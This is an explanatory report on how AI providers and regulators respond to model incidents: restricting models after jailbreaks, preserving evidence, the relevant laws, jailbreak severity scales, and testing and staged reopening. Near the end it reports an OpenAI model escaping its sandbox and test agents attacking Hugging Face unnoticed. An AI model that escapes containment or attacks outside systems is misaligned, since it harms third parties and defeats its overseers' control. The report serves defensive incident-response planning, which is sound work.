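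According to Microsoft, escalating unnecessarily does little harm, while escalating late can do a great deal. This is true of raising an alarm, which takes up a few people's time, but less true of restricting a model, which can stop thousands of businesses from working. A provider should therefore make it very easy for staff to raise an alarm, but require somewhat more evidence before it cuts off customers.

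Restrictions can also hinder the investigation. They can alert the attacker, who may then delete evidence. Anthropic risked alerting the attacker when it banned accounts during its 2025 espionage investigation. Investigators also lose a way to learn what the attacker wants and who else is involved. If engineers change the model or its classifiers, they may be unable to reproduce the original failure.

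But in the earlier example, if the incident is 80% likely to be real, each hour spent watching the attacker instead of withdrawing the model costs an expected $650,000. That might be worthwhile if the hour revealed 20 more of the attacker's accounts, but not if it only confirmed what investigators already believed. A cap on use or a read-only credential can be a good compromise, since it limits the damage and leaves some activity to study.

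### What to preserve first

Responders should start with the evidence that will disappear soonest:

1. The state of the machines involved, including running programs, open connections and an agent's record of its task. Switching off a machine erases its memory, so it is often better to refuse its requests or disconnect it from the network.
2. Logs and conversations that the provider's systems delete automatically. Staff can suspend the deletion.
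3. The exact versions of the model, its instructions, its safety classifiers and its tools, along with their settings and permissions.
4. The complete sequence of prompts, answers and commands. Staff should keep this apart from their theories about what it means.
5. The time of every restriction. Without this, investigators may mistake the effects of the response for the behaviour of the attacker or agent.

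Most of this can happen alongside containment. If harm is mounting quickly, responders should restrict first and accept that they will lose some evidence.

In June 2026, Microsoft published *See What Happened*, a playbook for investigating incidents that involve its Copilot assistant and Azure AI services, TechInformed reported. Microsoft says investigators need to establish what happened, which data was involved and whether anyone had authorised the activity. They can do this only if the system was already recording the relevant information.

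To protect users' privacy, AI companies often log little, delete data early and remove users' identities, which leaves less evidence for investigating an incident. Microsoft advises companies to settle this conflict between privacy and evidence before an incident. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention. If a provider keeps no conversations, its monitoring has to catch misuse as it happens, because investigators cannot go back and read them.

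### Who can order a restriction

Microsoft recommends putting one person in command of each incident. The commander has to weigh the experts' advice but doesn't have to be the best engineer, and everyone has to know that the decision is the commander's. O'Brien and colleagues suggest basing the work in a security operations centre, a team that typically watches a company's systems around the clock. In one of their scenarios, the centre's manager takes the matter to the company's head of information security and arranges an emergency meeting.

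Arranging a meeting takes time, so it makes sense to give junior staff some authority to act alone. In the earlier example, switching off the function by mistake for an hour costs $50,000, while an hour's delay in a real incident costs a net $550,000. A provider could let whoever is on call impose the narrow measure alone, but require approval for withdrawal from a senior manager, or from a deputy if the manager is asleep.

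Written conditions also make the decision easier. OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail. If one of those conditions arises, staff can point to a document the company has already approved instead of arguing for a restriction from the beginning.

### What the law requires and allows

Governments can also demand action. The table covers the main laws in the EU and the United States.

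| Law | Whom it covers | What it requires or allows | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 20 and 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants | The provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules, and report serious incidents | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The provider must report serious incidents and possible remedies without undue delay | Since 2 August 2025 |
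| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Providers of general-purpose models | The European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | The developer must report critical safety incidents to the state | Since 1 January 2026 |
| US export controls | Anyone who supplies controlled technology to foreigners | The Commerce Department can require a licence | First known use against a particular advanced model in June 2026 |

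A provider could meet every reporting deadline and still let an incident run for days, because the deadlines are much longer than the time it has for containment. Article 73 generally allows 15 days, or ten after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. SB 53 also allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Under Article 73, a provider investigating a serious incident must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the incident's cause. Retraining the model without telling them first could break this rule. Refusing requests but leaving the model unchanged is safer, because investigators can still examine it.

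OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan defines incidents broadly so that staff can act on events that no law requires them to report. Its teams separately assess whether an incident meets the criteria in California's law or other rules. The company can learn of an incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press.

The Commission's power under Article 93 comes closest to one designed specifically for withdrawing a model. The Commission can use it where necessary and appropriate, and can fine a provider that does not comply. SB 53 covers planning, transparency and reporting, so California can use it to penalise a company for hiding an incident but not to take a model offline.

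Export controls were the quickest of these powers in practice, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. Greenberg Traurig warned that they might also require a business to control indirect access, such as when a foreign employee uses an internal tool that sends requests to a restricted model. But these rules concern who receives a technology, so they provide no scale for judging how dangerous a jailbreak is and would not cover an American attacker in the United States.

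*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a permanent process to fill this gap. The government's AI testing centre and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models and rate their severity. Depending on the rating, the response could range from a patch to identity checks to cutting off public access. The government could also help protect the systems attackers were likely to target, which would reduce the harm without restricting the model.

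### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Providers and governments need a way to tell which jailbreaks justify a restriction, because few models would stay available for long if every jailbreak led to a shutdown. CNAS notes that in April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute needed only six hours to find a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked across many kinds of request.

When the government lifted its controls on Fable 5, Anthropic proposed four criteria it had developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, published a similar system in November. CNAS had suggested its own system in June.

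| What the criterion measures | Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far the attacker gets beyond existing tools | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of task the jailbreak works on | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| How little effort an attack takes | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | None |
| How easily others can obtain the technique | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
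| Whether it works in long conversations and agents' tasks | None | None | Depth |

In July, Anthropic turned its criteria into a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up the scores on the four criteria to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for example, if a repair will take a long time or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another.

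If a jailbreak gives the attacker nothing beyond existing tools, the scoring stops at 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

This standard favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute. The company had found that eight other models could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report, so the technique would probably score at or near 0. Anthropic wrote the draft after making that argument, so others have reason to check the scale. However, CNAS, which does not sell models, also rates abilities low when attackers can already get them elsewhere.

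The Forum scores each of its criteria from 0 to 3 and combines the scores into a final rating from low to critical, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The capability gain score limits how low or high the final rating can go, because simple addition would give a technique that scored 3 for capability gain and 0 on everything else the same total as one that scored 1, 1, 1 and 0. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the system before then.

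These ratings can improve the estimates a provider uses in the decision rule. Capability gain and breadth indicate how much harm an attacker could do, and the other criteria indicate how soon attackers could do it and how many could. But the ratings describe a technique, and the harm also depends on where people use the model. Kumari's *Explained* cites Microsoft's view that severity should reflect consequences, such as whether the attacker got into private data or triggered automated actions. The same jailbreak might make a simple chatbot write an offensive paragraph, but let an attacker steal data through an agent connected to a company's records.

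Anthropic has committed to a specific response only at the top of its severity scale. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, it promises to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It has not said which restrictions it would impose at lower levels, so customers cannot predict from a rating whether they will lose access.

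### Testing before access returns

The provider can use the same decision rule to restore access, counting only the harm that would remain after the repair. In the earlier example, with p at 80%, the provider withdraws the model. It should switch to the narrow measure once a repair has removed about 69% of the harm, and lift that measure too at about 90%. Waiting for a perfect repair would do more harm than it prevented, unless the remaining harm was irreversible.

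The provider has to test how well the repair works, and a few successful tests are weak evidence. If a fault appears once in 1,000 requests, 100 test requests have a 90% chance of showing no fault even if the repair did nothing. The provider needs about 3,000 clean results in a row to be 95% confident that the fault is now rarer than 1 in 1,000. Microsoft therefore recommends testing with varied inputs, then monitoring the system after each stage of the repair until written conditions for ending the monitoring are met.

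Random tests are a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because an attacker searches for the one request that still works. O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which the company trains its defences against the leaked model that attackers had used, and perhaps asks outsiders to certify the result. They also list the stricter option of banning the model's return to service until an independent review approves it.

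Before Fable 5 returned, the US government's testing centre examined both its old and new safeguards. Anthropic has since promised to share future safeguards with the government for independent tests. It also opened a programme for security researchers to report new jailbreaks. These checks are more convincing than a company's own tests, although the public has only Anthropic's summary of the government's findings.

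A repair can also close one route to harm and leave others open, as OpenAI found when it restarted its tests in July. Before restoring access, responders should confirm that they have closed the route they found and look for other ways to cause the same harm.

### Reopening in stages

A provider can limit the damage from a failed repair by restoring access gradually. Suppose a model receives a million requests a day and the fault still affects one in 1,000. If the provider readmits 1% of the traffic, it should see about ten failures on the first day, compared with about 1,000 if it readmits all of it. Ten failures are enough to show that something is wrong. A rarer fault could easily go unnoticed in such a small sample, so the provider has to keep watching for failures as it readmits more traffic.

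When access is restored in stages, the early users should resemble the later ones. Approved organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before the public regained access to Fable 5. Those organisations were unlikely to attack the safeguards, and Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Their experience therefore could not show how well Fable 5's new classifier would work once the public was using it, and the decision to restore Fable 5 relied mainly on tests done beforehand.

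Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services first, with the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. Until 7 July, subscribers on several plans could spend up to half their weekly allowance on the model, after which they had to pay for it with credits. Anthropic did not present these limits as safety measures, but they would have slowed some misuse.

OpenAI was more gradual in restoring access to the long-running model that had escaped its sandbox. After testing the new safeguards, it restored limited access for its own staff only. On 20 July, several weeks later, OpenAI reported no serious attempts to get round the safeguards since the model's return. That is encouraging, but it assumes the monitoring would have caught any such attempts. The same day, OpenAI found evidence that agents in separate tests had attacked Hugging Face a week earlier without OpenAI's knowledge.

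After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would not start its largest planned training run until it had used smaller runs to check how its models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked. A small run is easier to abandon and gives an agent less time to do harm. But it may miss problems that appear only in longer runs or with more capable models, so the larger run needs its own monitoring and a way to stop it that staff have tested.

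Returning users may find the model more restricted than before. OpenAI made the first version of its new monitor deliberately cautious, then adjusted it to interrupt people less often. Fable 5's new classifier wrongly flagged ordinary programming requests more often, and Anthropic said it would work to reduce these errors. A provider should set a date for reviewing emergency settings like these, because there is much less pressure to remove them once the model is back.
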